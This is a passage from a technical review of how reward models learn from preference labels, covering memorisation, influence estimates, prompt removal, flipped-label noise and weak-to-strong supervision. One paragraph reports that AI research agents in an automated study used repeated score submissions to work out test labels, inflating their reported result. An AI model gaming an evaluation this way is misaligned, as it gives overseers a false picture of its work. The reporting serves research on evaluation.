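where P is the average probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was present in 20 and absent from 5. All the pairs from one rater went in or out together; otherwise a reward model could learn that person's taste from the remaining pairs. The base model was Llama 3.2 1B, which they first fine-tuned on example answers. They did this for two datasets: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs and answers from 21 language models, and Community, with about 137,000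 pairs in which both answers came from the same model.

Verhoeven and colleagues then tried to predict these quantities from 84 annotated features of each answer and from the datasets' records about raters and models. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written the answers. The reward models favoured answers from some language models, did badly on unseen pairs where raters had rejected a favoured model's answer, and could fit such pairs only by memorising them. In Community, rater features were the second-strongest predictors. Most of their effect came from raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. The researchers found no difference between these raters and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics.

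They call both patterns dataset artefacts. For PRISM this is only partly right, because people also preferred the language models that the reward models favoured. Better language models write better answers, so some of the effect may be a response to quality. The raters in the second wave may also have wanted different qualities in an answer, which would be a real preference rather than an accident of recruitment.

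The findings on length and compliance are clearer. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that were longer or more complex, and to answers that complied with the request. When raters had preferred a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word, the models ranked the pair correctly mainly because they had trained on it. A larger backbone led to the same conclusions. The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was held out of only five runs. The regressions show associations, not causes.

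Accuracy on left-out pairs reflects both what the base model contributed and what the reward model learned from the labels on the remaining pairs, so low memorisation does not show that a verdict came from pretraining.

Removing every pair in PRISM one at a time would take about 58,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of each removal from a single trained model. Take a linear head on a frozen backbone, with *n* training pairs, δ_i for the activation difference in training pair *i*, and δ′ for that in the test pair. Including pair *i* changes the test pair's score difference by roughly

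(1/n) · P(wrong order for pair i) · δ′ᵀ H⁻¹ δ_i

H is the curvature matrix of the average loss, and it is large in directions that the training pairs already constrain. So one more pair has little effect if thousands of others push the head the same way. Razin and colleagues derived a similar expression for a single training step, but it has no H because it doesn't cover the rest of training.

Influence estimates can help show whether the labels supplied a fact or selected a general feature, which accuracy can't. If a verdict about Jupiter depends mostly on a few training pairs about planets, the labels probably supplied the fact. If the influence is spread over thousands of pairs on other subjects, the labels selected some general feature, and inspecting the most influential pairs may reveal whether it was correctness or length. The estimates don't show what the base model contributed through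 its activations, because the formula ranks preference pairs, not pretraining documents. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, which one or two passes over the data may not achieve. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't need that assumption because they retrained the model and measured the effect of removal directly, though they removed all of a rater's pairs at once.

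### Removing the prompt or part of the answer

In the earlier example, the question was which planet has the shortest day, and the answers were "Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours" and "Mercury, because it is the smallest planet". Both answers contain true statements, so even someone who knows astronomy can't tell which is better without the question. If a reward model prefers the Jupiter answer by the same margin after an experimenter deletes the question, its preference does not depend on knowing which planet has the shortest day.

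*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, in which each prompt was replaced with random ones from the same dataset. The score differences between chosen and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values. The paper's explanation is that a given pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt in the training data, so a reward model can lower the Bradley-Terry loss by looking at the answers alone. The model had been trained on both datasets used in this test, which may have made the prompts matter less than they would for new answers.

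*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that predict whether a solution to a math problem is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the average accuracy of the picks on four benchmarks. In the last column, each solution is paired with the wrong question.

| Generator | Reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
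|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B (scores outcomes), best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B (scores steps), best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the Qwen generator, removing the question took away almost none of the reward models' gain, but that gain was only two or three points. The Llama results are more informative, since the reward models kept 71% and 77% of their gain without the question and none of it with a wrong question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and do not really understand the problem.

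The evidence supports a weaker claim. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reward model with real mathematical knowledge could find many errors without the question. For the Llama model that scores outcomes, removing the question hurt performance about as much as removing half of the solution (32.2, versus 32.2 without the first half and 32.6 without the second). Supplying a wrong question also hurt performance, which shows that the reward models do use the question.

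Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the scores more than removing the question did, and they treat that as further evidence that reward models score responses on consistency. But a solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one, so a knowledgeable judge should also change its score.

Cutting the solution down to its final answer changed the scores the most. A reward model that had worked out the answer independently could still have recognised it. These reward models seem to depend on the written steps, which suggests that they use whatever mathematics they have from pretraining to check work rather than to solve the problem themselves. Alternatively, they may score bare answers unreliably because such answers were rare in training.

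Comparing two answers to one prompt can also hide an effect of the prompt, since a wrong prompt may lower both scores equally. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) looked for such shared shifts by comparing scores across prompts. With the original prompts, the average score of a prompt's answers correlated with their average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The reward models were therefore using the prompt to judge how good a set of answers was. Some of them had been trained only on pairs, where shared shifts do not change the loss. Their labels did not directly reward this ability, so it may well come from the base model.

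A stricter test would keep the answers and change the question so that the correct choice reverses. If the new question is "Which planet is the smallest?", the reward model should prefer Mercury. A model that scores the answers without using the question must get one of the two questions wrong, because it ranks the answers the same way both times.

### Filtering the pretraining text

All of these ablations leave the base model's knowledge in place. To remove some of it, an experimenter could pretrain two small language models from scratch, one on an ordinary corpus and one on the same corpus with the astronomy replaced by an equal amount of other text. Each would serve as the base for two reward models, one trained on preference pairs that include astronomy and one on pairs that don't.

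If reward models built on the ordinary base can judge astronomy questions and those built on the filtered base cannot, the facts came from pretraining. If the filtered-base models do as well once the labels include astronomy, they should be tested on facts that those labels never mentioned. Success on these questions would mean that the labels taught something more general than the facts themselves, or that the filter missed some astronomy text.

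Each corpus would need several pretraining seeds, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Pretraining that many models is feasible at the smallest size they used, 220 million parameters. But a model that small may learn too little astronomy for the filter to make a difference.

Filtering out a whole topic also removes the vocabulary a model needs to understand the questions. Adding invented facts to one of two otherwise identical corpora would avoid this. If the added text describes a fictional planet with a nine-hour day, that fact appears in no other document, so a reward model built on the other corpus could learn it only from a preference label.

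## Random label noise and shuffled labels

An experimenter can also keep every training pair but make some of the labels wrong, usually by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, and then test the reward model on pairs with their original labels. Reward models often do almost as well as they do without the swaps. This does not establish that the base model already held the right answers, because most of this tolerance is expected on statistical grounds alone, and a model without any pretraining can show it too.

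### Flipping, replacing, shuffling and inverting

The flip rate *p* is the share of preference pairs in which the experimenter swaps the chosen and rejected answers. At 50% the labels carry no information about the raters' choices, and at 100% every label is inverted.

Some papers report the share of labels replaced at random rather than the share flipped. With two possible labels, a random replacement matches the original half of the time, so replacing half of the labels flips about a quarter of them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) uses this convention for images in ten classes, where only a tenth of the replacements match the original. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) replaces labels only with incorrect ones, which for two classes means flipping them. "50% noise" on preference pairs would therefore leave a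 usable signal if the labels were replaced at random, but none if they were flipped.

Shuffling moves the existing labels among the pairs. If the data file always lists the chosen answer first, all the labels are the same and shuffling changes nothing. The experimenter has to put the two answers in random order before shuffling, which gives a flip rate of about 50%. If the first answer was the chosen one in 60% of pairs, shuffling flips only 48% of the labels.

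### What statistics alone predicts

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *P*. After random flips, a label favours A either because the rater preferred A and the label stayed, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

P_noisy = (1 − p) · P + p · (1 − P) = p + (1 − 2p) · P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P_noisy − ½ = (1 − 2p) · (P − ½)

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often the labels favour A, so with enough data a reward model learns P_noisy. If *p* is below 50%, the answer that raters prefer still has a predicted probability above one half. At 50%, both answers have a probability of one half, and above 50% the preferences reverse.

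With a flip rate of 30%, even a pair on which all raters agree has a P_noisy of 0.7, so the largest log-odds the model can learn are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A clean score difference of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, shrinks to a score difference of 0.63.

The labels also become less informative. The signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p while the random scatter stays about the same, so the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)².

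| Flip rate | 1 − 2p | Largest learned log-odds | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 100 times |

In the earlier example with 1,001 features, about 580 clean pairs were enough to find the one feature that agreed with raters 70% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, that feature would agree with only 58% of the labels, and finding it would take about 3,600 pairs. Many preference datasets are much larger than that.

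Noise tolerance alone is not evidence of pretrained knowledge, because a model without any can also tolerate noise. Suppose a model scores each answer by multiplying its word count by a single learned weight, and raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, 54% still favour the longer answer. With 10,000 training pairs, the standard error of that share is half a percentage point, so the weight almost certainly comes out positive, and accuracy on clean test pairs is 60%, the same as with no flipped labels. Even at a flip rate of 45%, the weight has the right sign in about 98% of runs.

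Differences between Bradley-Terry scores must add up, so if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels changes these log-odds to 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81. The first two no longer sum to the third, so the fitted scores can only approximate all three. They keep the original order if every pair of answers is compared equally often, but this isn't guaranteed in real datasets.

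The flips must also be unrelated to the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula but lets the flip probability differ from pair to pair. An average flip rate of 30% could then mean that every label on one topic is wrong and the rest are right. The model would learn reversed preferences on that topic, because errors that a model can imitate do not average out. Wen and colleagues found that self-generated labels beat equally accurate labels with random errors, so which labels are wrong can matter as much as how many.

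### Accuracy under flipped labels

Shen and colleagues flipped labels in the four datasets from their learning-curve experiments and found that accuracy dropped little until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of labels were flipped. All the base models except the chat model are pretrained only.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
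|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the losses, because guessing would also retain much of the clean-label accuracy. If a reward model scored 70% with clean labels, retaining 78.9% of that would mean an accuracy of 55.2%. Guessing would give 50%, which is 71% of the clean-label accuracy.

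Statistically, flipping 30% of the labels should do about as much harm as discarding 84% of the pairs, and Shen and colleagues' learning curves allow a rough check of this. On HH-RLHF, the reward models needed only 10–25% of the clean data, depending on the model, to reach 95% of full accuracy. With 30% of the labels flipped, they kept only 79–93% of full accuracy. The noise seems to have done more harm than the loss of information alone would, perhaps because the models partly fitted the wrong labels. These results therefore show no extra tolerance of noise for pretrained knowledge to explain.

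*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is about choice blindness, the tendency of people not to notice when someone swaps their choice for another. In its human experiment, 50 participants compared AI answers and then had to justify some of their choices, and they noticed only 9% of the swaps. Wu then flipped training labels in HH-RLHF to see what undetected swaps would do to a reward model. Wu trained the reward models on all 160,800 training pairs, starting from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), both pretrained only.

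DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It was still above 61% at the 30% rate, but at 50% it had fallen by 17.4 points, to about chance. According to the formula, a flip rate of 30% leaves about as much information as 26,000 clean pairs, so the modest loss at that rate is unsurprising.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used a much smaller dataset, HelpSteer2, with about 8,700 training pairs. Its labels rate the first answer against the second on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The loss extends Bradley-Terry by learning the boundaries between levels. They replaced labels with random draws from the seven levels. If a pair had a preferred answer, the replacement reverses the preference three times in seven, keeps it three times in seven, and makes it a tie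 once in seven. The second column of the table gives the resulting flip rate among pairs that are not ties. The base model was the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the scores are from RewardBench.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
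| 50% | 23% | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 36% | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 53.2 |

With 75% of the labels replaced, the data held roughly as much information as 600 clean pairs, yet the reward model still ranked 87% of the easy chat pairs correctly. Something in the base model must have made those pairs easy to learn. It could be knowledge of what makes a good answer or a surface feature that an instruction-tuned model represents prominently, since a few labels are enough to select either one.

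Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried milder noise that moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The average was 80.8 when they shifted 75% of the labels and 84.6 when they shifted all of them. The four-point drop after replacing 25% of labels at random is therefore within the range of differences that this milder noise produced.

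Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and gives similar results. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO on 19,852 pairs to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B model already tuned on chat examples. Accuracy on clean preferences fell only slightly as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%. Text quality may be more sensitive to flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites earlier work in which a 10% increase in flipping lowered a language model's win rate by 30%.

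### Why accuracy and margin come apart

Wu also measured the average margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. According to a fitted curve, the margin had halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, although accuracy had barely changed.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so multiplying every score difference by 0.4 would cut the average margin by 60% without changing accuracy. Randomly flipping labels shrinks score differences in roughly this way. It changes which answer scores higher only where the difference under clean labels was small compared with the error in estimating it.

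Wu's counts of changed verdicts fit this account. At a flip rate of 10%, 11.3% of verdicts differed from those of the model trained on clean labels, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. So about 6.1% of verdicts must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, which would be expected if most of them were near-ties. Some of these verdicts would probably also have changed between two runs on clean labels with different random seeds.

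The formula also predicts roughly where the margin should halve. This happens at a flip rate of 25% for weak preferences and earlier for strong ones, at about 20% for a clean difference of 2 and about 10% for a difference of 4. DeBERTa's halving point of 16.3% is within this range, but Gemma's, at 32.6%, is later than the formula gives for any single pair. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. However, one pass at a low learning rate may have left Gemma's margins below their full size in the clean run, or Gemma may have fitted individual labels in the noisy runs, making its margins there too large. The two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate as well as size, so a late halving point is poor evidence of pretrained knowledge.

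In Shen and colleagues' experiments, too, predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose. On RewardBench, this brought them closer to how often the predictions were right. For UltraFeedback, the average gap fell from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%, so the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident.

The probabilities collapsed fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may already have been noisier. The factors of 1 − 2p for existing and added noise multiply. If 15% of the original labels are wrong and the experimenter flips another 30% at random, the combined factor is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the total flip rate is 36%. A reported flip rate therefore understates the noise the model trained on.

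### Inverted labels

If pretrained knowledge could override the labels, a reward model trained on inverted labels might still prefer correct answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and, for every training pair, averaged the models' differences in score between the chosen and rejected answers. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the answer that the rater had rejected. They then sorted the pairs by this average, split them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

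Models trained on the lowest 20% of the data did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next 20% scored about 50%, and those trained on the rest did well. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the lowest 20% and retrained, accuracy recovered. The base model's pretrained knowledge did not stop the reward model from learning reversed preferences.

This result is limited evidence about truth. Wang and colleagues selected the lowest pairs because the ten models, using patterns learned from the whole dataset, ranked them against their labels, and those patterns need not involve correctness. If the models had learned only to prefer longer answers, the lowest tenths would contain the pairs in which raters chose the shorter one. Training on those pairs would produce a preference for short answers and below-chance accuracy. However, GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the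 labels on the 500 validation pairs that scored lowest by the same measure, which is some outside evidence that many of the labels were wrong.

Wu also ran a targeted experiment on HH-RLHF, in which flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The formula predicts the opposite, because flipping a pair on which raters are evenly split changes nothing, while flipping a clear one does the most damage. If the smallest margins included negative ones, flipping those pairs should even have helped, as it did for Wang and colleagues. It is hard to draw conclusions from this result until someone reproduces it.

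Inverting every label is uninformative for an ordinary reward model, because its head starts from random weights and has no preferred direction. Suppose one run starts with head *w* and the original labels, and another starts with −*w* and all the labels inverted. Every score in the second run has the opposite sign, so the loss and each update to the backbone are the same in both runs. The two finished models rank every pair in opposite orders. Since *w* and −*w* are equally likely starting points, accuracy under full inversion must average 100% minus the clean accuracy, regardless of what the base model learned in pretraining. The test is more useful for a model that outputs its judgments as words, because "true" and "false" have meanings before training starts.

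### What pure noise leaves behind

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, so any pattern in a reward model's scores must come from something other than the labels. Wu found that a model trained this way tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

Wu compares this with a correlation of 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels, but that figure is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The Pearson correlation for the model trained on pure noise was 0.15, no higher than for the clean-label model. The increase at moderate noise is better supported, because the Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.29 at 30%. As the labels become less informative, a model can probably still learn a simple feature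 such as length after it can no longer learn subtler ones.

Coin-toss labels are as likely to push the head towards short answers as towards long ones, so the correlation between reward and length must average zero over many runs. Training a model on pure noise therefore does not reveal a default preference for long answers.

A reward model trained on random labels can still produce scores that correlate strongly with a feature such as length, either positively or negatively. For a head on a frozen backbone, each training pair moves the weights along δ, the difference between its two answers' activations. Random labels make the sign of each step random. These steps add up most in the directions where the differences are largest. If the activations vary strongly with length, the final head will usually have a large length component, positive in some runs and negative in others. Training on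 noise therefore shows which features are prominent in the base model's activations for these pairs, but not which ones the base model associates with a good answer.

In the last row of Afsharrad and colleagues' table, the model trained on entirely random labels scored 66.8 on reasoning, higher than the model with half its labels intact, and 44.1 on hard chat. These scores probably reflect chance, as each came from a single random seed. If many reasoning pairs share the same incidental difference between the chosen and rejected answers, a meaningless direction will get most of them right together or wrong together, and another seed could have given 33. To use noise as a probe of the base model, an experimenter would need to train on dozens of random labellings and report the spread of results for each category. An unusually wide spread would mean that some prominent feature separates the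 chosen answers from the rejected ones, though that feature could be as superficial as answer length.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the clean reward model. Picks by the model trained on pure noise were no better than random ones. That model's own scores for its picks still rose with the number of candidates, because the maximum of a set of numbers tends to rise as the set grows. A rising score is therefore not evidence that a reward model learned anything.

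### The same noise on different base models

An experimenter can use label noise to study the effect of pretraining by applying it to two models that differ only in their pretraining. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) did this in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* for a different task, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, with up to 50% of the labels permuted.

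Training went through three phases. Accuracy first rose quickly on both the training and validation data. It then plateaued for several passes, during which BERT's predictions for the mislabelled words did not follow the wrong labels. In the third phase, BERT started to memorise the wrong labels, and validation accuracy fell. During the plateau, 30% noise reduced validation performance by only 0.9%. A randomly initialised copy of BERT did worse overall and had no plateau, and its fit to the wrong labels improved throughout training. Since the architecture and the labels were the same, the plateau must be an effect of pretraining.

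The resistance to noise also makes rare but correct labels harder to learn. BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare type of name before it learned to predict it at all. If reward models behave similarly, a correct fact that appears in a single preference label will have as little effect as a single wrong label. This would favour facts from pretraining over facts from labels, regardless of which are true.

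Experiments on images suggest that pretraining helps with label noise only if it suits the task. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* found that pretrained networks lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained from scratch as the noise increased. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found the same on everyday images, but pretraining on ordinary photographs did not help on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue scans. This is evidence that the tolerance comes from relevant features and not just a better starting point for training.

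The closest comparison for reward models is among Shen and colleagues' four base models, where a stronger base did not reliably help. Averaged over the four datasets, the 350-million-parameter OPT kept 92.8% of its accuracy and the pretrained-only Llama 2 7B kept 87.9%, though a stronger base may have more accuracy to lose. The chat version of Llama 2 kept 92.4%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so its advantage on that dataset may come from those earlier labels.

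A better experiment would train a pretrained and a randomly initialised reward model on the same pairs at several flip rates, and also on clean subsets of different sizes. Both models need the same number of pairs because any model tolerates more noise when it has more pairs. The clean subsets are necessary because a randomly initialised model usually needs more data, so it would lose more accuracy at a flip rate of 30% even if noise only reduced the information by a factor of six. If each model does as well with noisy labels at this flip rate as with a clean subset one-sixth the size, the noisy runs add nothing to the learning curves from clean data. If only the randomly initialised model does worse than that, pretraining protects against fitting wrong labels. Showing that the protected judgments concern correctness would also require conflict cases in the test set.

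### Memorising random labels

A network with enough weights can fit labels that have no pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) trained image classifiers on completely random labels, using the same settings as for the real labels. The classifiers reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

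Reward models have more than enough weights to memorise random labels, but they usually train for only one or two passes over the data. In the first pass, the model scores each pair before that pair's label has affected the weights. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, the accuracy of these scores is 50% on average, whatever the size of the network. Memorisation of a label can be detected only when the model scores the same pair again.

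Developers disagree about how much a second pass matters. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, states that its reward models memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones. *RewardBench 2*, by contrast, found that a second pass sometimes helped. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained for five passes with every label random, their model's fit to the training data barely improved. This may be because their learning rate was a fortieth of Cohere's first-stage peak, and with small updates a model memorises little about any one pair.

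An experimenter comparing noise tolerance has to keep the number of training passes and the learning rate fixed. A model trained for one pass may look robust only because it had no chance to memorise the wrong labels.

Memorisation in ordinary training also differs from memorisation of noise. Verhoeven and colleagues found that it was concentrated in pairs where raters had expressed a strong preference. Training on such a pair made a reward model much more likely to rank it correctly, but on unseen pairs, preference strength made little difference to accuracy except at the extremes. They call this a misallocation because a good reward model would rank the obvious pairs correctly without having seen them and use its capacity for the difficult ones. For one of their two datasets, the training loss included preference strength, which would itself push the model to fit pairs with strong preferences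 harder.

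## Training on wrong labels from a weaker supervisor

Random label noise cannot show whether a reward model follows its labels or its base model's knowledge, because both favour the same answer as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

A supervisor's systematic errors can help show whether a reward model is fitting the labels or relying on pretrained knowledge. Suppose a weak supervisor can't judge astronomy answers and favours any that contain the word "because". Asked which planet has the shortest day, it will prefer "Mercury, because it is the smallest planet" to the correct answer, "Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours". It will repeat the mistake on every similar pair, so collecting more of its labels won't correct the error. A reward model that fits these labels will score the Mercury answer higher, while one that relies on pretrained knowledge will score the Jupiter answer higher.

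Human preference labels probably contain many errors of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and other AI judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and linked such biases to their training data. Because nobody has a list of the human raters' mistakes, researchers often replace the rater with a small language model and hold back the correct labels so they can count the small model's mistakes.

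### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns and colleagues, whose chess models trained on easy puzzles and faced hard ones, built most of their 2023 study around this replacement. Each experiment needs three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that the experimenters fine-tune on correct labels. Its predictions on new examples become the weak labels.
2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the weak labels only.
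3. The strong ceiling is the same larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

All three then take the same test, which has correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

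PGR leaves out how the student did in conflict cases. On a task with two possible verdicts, two students can both score 70% under a 60% supervisor and get there differently. One that agrees with the supervisor on 90% of test items has kept all of its correct verdicts and corrected a quarter of its errors. One that agrees on 80% has corrected three-eighths of the errors but spoiled one in twelve of the correct verdicts. In general,

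share of errors corrected = ½ + (student accuracy − agreement) / (2 × supervisor's error rate)

so a student has overruled more than half of the supervisor's errors exactly when its accuracy is higher than its agreement with the supervisor. It is worth reporting agreement next to PGR for this reason.

### The first results for reward models

Burns and colleagues used pretrained-only models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors.

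A low PGR can mean either that the student copied the supervisor's errors despite having the relevant knowledge from pretraining, or that it lacked that knowledge. The ceiling can also include knowledge learned from the correct labels, although Burns and colleagues describe it as, intuitively, all of the strong model's knowledge. If ChatGPT's raters had preferences that nobody could guess from web text, such as a house style, the ceiling model would learn them from the correct labels, while the weak supervisor's labels might convey only some of them. PGR would then fall even though the student had used all of its relevant pretrained knowledge.

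Some of the shortfall clearly came from the student imitating its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first pass over the data. It had not yet seen any pair twice, so it was learning mistakes that recur across the supervisor's labels, not memorising individual pairs. BERT, by contrast, began to fit randomly permuted labels only after several passes. Stopping each student at its peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels, which the weakly supervised setup assumes are unavailable.

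The most effective remedy for the reward models was to give the student extra training before it saw the weak labels, which were left unchanged. Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of all the prompts and answers in the comparison data, including the answers that raters had ranked last, without showing it which answers were preferred. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best point, it brought PGR to about 30–40%.

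Because the weak labels stayed the same, the gain must come from the changed starting model. Burns and colleagues suggest that the extra text makes the relevant features more prominent. The text may also add knowledge, since people or stronger models could have written some of the answers, and a model learns something about good answers by learning to predict them.

The agreement figures are more direct evidence about conflict cases. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. But larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to fit any pattern and were trained only to imitate. With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label gives the right answer, so larger students were right more often where the labels were wrong. This is hard to explain without appealing to the base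 model. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data, which is compatible with the larger models knowing more.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. On the language benchmarks, this term reduced copying of the supervisor's errors. It also raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. In a few settings, the student agreed with the supervisor less often than the supervisor was correct. For the reward models, generative fine-tuning remained the best method.

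### A later attempt on chat preferences

Chat preferences have remained difficult for the standard methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise the pretrained-only Qwen3-4B. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test that included other preference benchmarks. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days.

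Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on the student's own judgments. One, with a PGR of 0.78, first prompts the untrained student to pick the better answer, using several wordings and both answer orders. It uses the replies to estimate how much to trust each weak label, then trains the student on a combination of the replies and the weak labels. This is close to the label-free training of Internal Coherence Maximization. A high PGR from such a method is evidence that the student already had the knowledge, but not that training on the weak labels alone would have elicited it.

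The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used the scores to work out test labels, so 0.97 may be too high. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the method that scored 0.78 on production data with Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They found that the untrained model's preferences on the production pairs were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped.

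### Equally accurate labels with different errors

The kind of errors in the labels can matter more than how many there are. Burns and colleagues showed this first on SciQ, a set of science questions. They ran the questions through a medium-sized pretrained model, saved its activations and trained linear probes on them. A supervisor probe could use only the first *k* activations, while the student probe could use all of them. The student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the activations the supervisor lacked. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

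When trained on the supervisors' own labels, the student did only slightly better than the supervisors. It had information that they lacked, but it agreed with them far more often than they were right, because training on their labels rewarded copying. Agreement was below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the finite training set and a light penalty on the weights.

Another experiment used correct labels with enough of them flipped at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. The student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves, because random flips average out.

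A third version added random flips to the labels from the supervisor with 300 activations. The student removed this noise but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

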